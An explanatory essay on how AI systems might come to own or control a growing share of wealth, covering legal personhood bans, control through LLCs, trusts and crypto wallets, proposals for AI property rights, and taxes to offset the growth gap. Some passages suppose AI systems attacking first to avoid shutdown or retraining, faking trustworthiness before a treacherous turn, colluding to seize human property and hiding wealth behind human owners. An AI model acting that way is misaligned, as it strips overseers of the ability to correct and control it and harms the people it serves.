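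*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who can buy public AI stocks but not private stakes or companies that don't exist yet. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they consume 25% less than before. Public AI stocks gain value, which gives households some protection. But if such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, demand for that protection pushes the price-to-dividend ratio of AI stocks to roughly twice that of other stocks. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

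Millidge also argues that original owners must lose their share over time if any of the gains from growth go to newcomers. If the original owners receive only a fraction v of the new wealth that their share of capital would entitle them to, their share is multiplied by (1 + v) ÷ 2 each time the economy doubles.

| Part of their proportional gain that original owners receive | Their share after ten doublings |
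|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 6% |

Ten doublings take about 230 years at 3% growth, but about 12 years if the economy doubles every 14 months. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which would make the dilution of their share severe.

But the newcomers who displaced the aristocrats were people, so the human share of capital did not fall. AI systems could displace human owners in the same way only if they founded companies and kept the shares, or kept some of what they earned working for people. Founding a leading AI developer without outside money looks almost impossible now. Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, as Ortutay reports, and it has sold shares to help pay for its plans. Investors who supply that much money get a large part of the company.

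A business that only rented AI workers would need far less capital, so an AI founder could keep a larger share of the business. But the AI founder would compete with human founders who could rent the same workers and, at least at first, would have more money and more access to investors.

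## Property law, taxes and spending rules

Today, an AI system cannot legally keep what it earns. Under US law it is property, so its earnings belong to someone else, usually the company that runs it or the customer whose account it works in. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that someone who makes a deal with an AI system can refuse to pay, and the system cannot sue. If they do pay, the system's owner can take the money, even after promising to share it. Salib told the podcast host Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that a bank probably couldn't open an account for an AI system, and that nothing in the law would prohibit OpenAI's chief executive from emptying a model's digital wallet.

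Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states and adds Tennessee to those that have passed one. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and Utah's extends to plants and the weather. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. Fox News describes a Missouri bill that would stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles.

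These laws decide who can hold title, but an AI system might still control wealth without it.

### Control without title

A company is the most obvious way to do this. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but nothing stops them from following an AI system's advice on every decision. Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholars Lynn LoPucki and Shawn Bayern, who argue that software could run one. In Bayern's version, a person sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, then withdraws, leaving it with no human member. Many states don't require LLCs to disclose their owners, so outsiders might not notice.

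Wyoming and Tennessee also recognize "decentralized autonomous organizations", which are companies that members govern through software. Tennessee therefore allows an algorithm to help govern a company, even though it denies personhood to AI systems.

In a trust, a trustee holds property and must use it as the founder instructed. The founder could instruct the trustee to follow an AI system's decisions. Trammell and Patel note that families can now more easily set up trusts that give heirs no right to spend the money quickly. Such a trust could also protect an AI-run fund from people who wanted to withdraw the money.

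A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a legal owner. Anyone with its secret key can move the coins, so an AI system that had the only copy would control the money regardless of the law. But the system has to run on somebody's computer, and that person may be able to copy the key or switch the system off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey by the research consortium IC3, concludes that crypto tools don't by themselves give AI agents independent control, according to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*. Other IC3 research surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence that most platforms for AI trading agents traded autonomously, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*.

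### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to own property openly, because they think this would make people safer. They consider systems that have their own goals and could do great harm, but couldn't be sure of winning a conflict without heavy losses. The company that owns such a system gains by switching it off or retraining it, and the system gains by preventing this, perhaps by attacking first. In their illustration, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

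Contracts could change this by making trade possible. People might sell an AI system computing time in return for a new vaccine, and either side could sue if the other cheated. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no courts to enforce it. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. For this to work, AI systems also need the right to own what they earn and to sue people who damage them or their property.

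This total leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but discounting also limits the total value of all future trades. If each side valued every trade 1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 300. With their numbers, trade beats attack only if the discount is below about 0.06% per trade. A discount that low is plausible for daily trades, where it comes to about 20% a year, but not for yearly ones. Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking.

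People also need something to sell. An AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its servers, so that it could use all its computing for work it valued more. This works if the system is short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If it is short of energy, it does better to take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib also accepted Filan's point that wages could fall below what people need to survive. People couldn't save anything from such wages, so even peaceful trade might not slow the growth of the AI share.

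Salib and Goldstein recognize that AI systems could use their property rights to become rich and then dangerous. They argue that wealth also gives an AI system something to lose, so the law can punish it. A system that expects people to switch it off has no reason to fear a fine. Governments could let a system keep its property rights only if it didn't improve itself without human oversight, didn't buy weapons or political influence, and reported how it used its computing power. Fines would depend on how far a violation helped the system escape control, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely.

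These rules address the danger that rich AI systems would attack people, but they don't limit how much those systems could own. An AI owner could obey them all, reinvest everything and still end up with most of the world's wealth.

### Companies that people own and AI systems run

The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would leave legal ownership with people. A human owner could take out all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. But if the business was doing well, the owner might prefer to pay its AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. If owners everywhere paid 1% of their wealth a year and the managers invested it, AI systems would hold half of all wealth in about 68 years, the same time it would take if they diverted the money.

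Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that, without A-corps, a few AI companies might well receive the gains from automation. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only as they built a record of trustworthiness. A size limit would directly hold down the share of capital that AI controls, but a system planning a treacherous turn would also build a good record, and so could be allowed to grow.

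The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property. He expects the best returns to go to AI systems instructed to seek them. But he thinks AI systems that can't own anything will find it very hard to do business. He also doubts that human property would stay safe. Groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth, and AI systems could agree to take people's property while respecting one another's.

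The claim about returns holds only if there is a growth gap, which human owners could close by giving the same instructions to the same systems. The claim about seizure doesn't depend on a gap. Salib and Goldstein support it with the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted the richest Jewish merchants and took their assets. This made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portugal, but their reluctance didn't protect the victims.

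### A tax that cancels the growth gap

In the growth equation, g = r − c − t, a government can directly change t, the tax rate. Suppose AI-controlled capital would otherwise grow 2 percentage points a year faster than human-controlled capital. A yearly tax of 2% on AI wealth, with no matching tax on people, would make both grow equally fast, so their shares of total capital would stay the same. If the gap were 20 points, the tax would have to be 20%.

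AI owners would still get richer under this tax, at the same rate as people. This matters for Salib and Goldstein's argument because a tax that took everything would leave AI systems with no reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies that heavily, even though the companies can't vote, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

The tax could be lower if the government gave the revenue to people and they saved it, because human wealth would then grow faster too. The rate that holds shares constant becomes

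tax rate = growth gap × human share of wealth

If AI-owned wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than human-owned wealth before tax, an annual tax on AI-owned wealth can keep its share of total wealth constant. When the revenue goes to people who save it, the required tax rate is about 2% if AI systems own 1% of wealth, 1% if they own half, and 0.2% if they own 90%. If people spend the money instead, the rate has to be 2% whatever share AI systems own.

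### Taxes on income, inheritance and saving

This table shows how other policies affect the gap if all capital earns 5%, AI owners spend nothing, and people spend 2% of their wealth each year. It leaves out what the government does with the revenue.

| Policy | AI growth | Human growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| 20% tax on everyone's income from capital | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
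| 40% tax on AI owners' income | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 2% tax on AI owners' wealth | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 30% inheritance tax, paid once every 30 years | 5% | 1.8% | 3.2 points |
| 25% tax on everyone's saving | 3.75% | 2.25% | 1.5 points |
| Everyone must spend at least 2% of wealth | 3% | 3% | 0 |

An income tax on AI owners must take the same fraction of their return as people spend of theirs to close the gap, which here is two fifths. If people spent more, the rate would have to be higher. For example, if capital earned 20% and people spent 16.4% of their wealth, as they would with a very strong preference for steady consumption, the tax would have to take 82% of AI income.

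Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves. Such a tax should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. But an AI owner that never died would never pay it, so the tax would widen the gap in growth between AI-controlled and human-controlled capital. A flat tax on consumption has a similar problem, since an AI owner that consumed nothing would not pay it.

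Christiano has suggested taxing savers. Because people save too, a flat tax on saving would narrow the gap only slightly. The tax would have to fall on saving above some level. A minimum spending rule would have much the same effect. Trammell and Patel suggest applying one to individuals, and describe it as a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. US charitable foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets a year, although they have ways around the rule. The minimum would need to rise with returns. If capital earned 20% a year and people chose to spend 11% of their wealth, AI-controlled capital that spent only a 5% minimum would still grow 6 percentage points a year faster.

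A spending rule lets an AI that owns capital choose what to buy, and it might buy political influence or computing that makes it more capable. The rule would also apply to patient people and family trusts, whose savings could otherwise help limit AI's share of capital.

### Capital that moves abroad

A tax on AI wealth gives the owners of that wealth a reason to move it elsewhere. They can do this by building their next factory abroad, without moving the ones they already have. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or after at most a year at a 100% return.

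They expect capital to become more mobile for other reasons too. Equipment that wears out or goes out of date sooner needs replacing sooner, and the owner can put the replacement in another country. Robot factories wouldn't need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

A tax that misses a small part of AI wealth only delays the shift in shares. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and a 2% annual tax covers nine tenths of it. The untaxed tenth keeps growing at the faster rate, so AI systems reach half of all wealth in about 344 years, instead of 230 without the tax. With a 20-point gap and a 20% tax, they reach half in 34 years instead of 23.

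Other countries can pressure a tax haven today because its economy is small. Trammell and Patel warn that a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the rest of the world combined. They hope AI will make a global tax easier to monitor and enforce, but aren't confident it will. Governments could tax land and minerals without driving them abroad, but this tax could raise no more than the small share of income that natural resources earn, and human owners would pay it too.

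### Telling AI income from company income

Davidson thinks people could easily tax AI systems' wages at more than 50% and keep the proceeds. In the table's economy, a 50% tax on everything AI owners earned would more than close the gap. A commenter replied that taxing AI systems would be about as hard as taxing companies, because they could join together in a legal organization where wages, trade, investment and consumption were hard to tell apart. Davidson agreed that this could be a distinctive way to avoid tax, but said the problem could arise even if AI systems earned no wages. He still thought a tax would work well where they did earn wages.

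Suppose an A-corp buys $1 million of computing. It could report the purchase as a running cost to reduce its income tax, or as its AI manager's own consumption to satisfy a minimum spending rule. The same chips could be used for the business and for the manager's consumption on the same day. A wealth tax doesn't depend on how the purchase is classified, but it requires the tax office to value the company, which is difficult if its most valuable asset is secret technology.

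A tax on wealth that AI systems own would also miss wealth that they control in a person's name. If the law denies AI systems personhood, all the wealth they control is held this way, so the tax would collect nothing. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would bring more of this wealth into the open by giving AI systems a legal way to build up assets that courts could see and confiscate. But the public register they propose couldn't show whether an A-corp's manager still served its human owner.

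### Whether governments would collect the tax

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in a fully automated economy, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep much of what they earned to encourage them to work. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would stay in charge once they provided neither economic output nor military strength. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a government with a robot army could put down a revolt without any popular support. They think people might keep some political power if enough of them could still do serious damage, even when their labor was no longer needed.

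A tax on AI wealth would probably be easiest to pass early. If AI systems owned 1% of the world's wealth, a 2% tax would cost them about $100 billion a year. If they owned half, the tax would cost them about $5 trillion a year, and they would have 50 times as much money to fight it.
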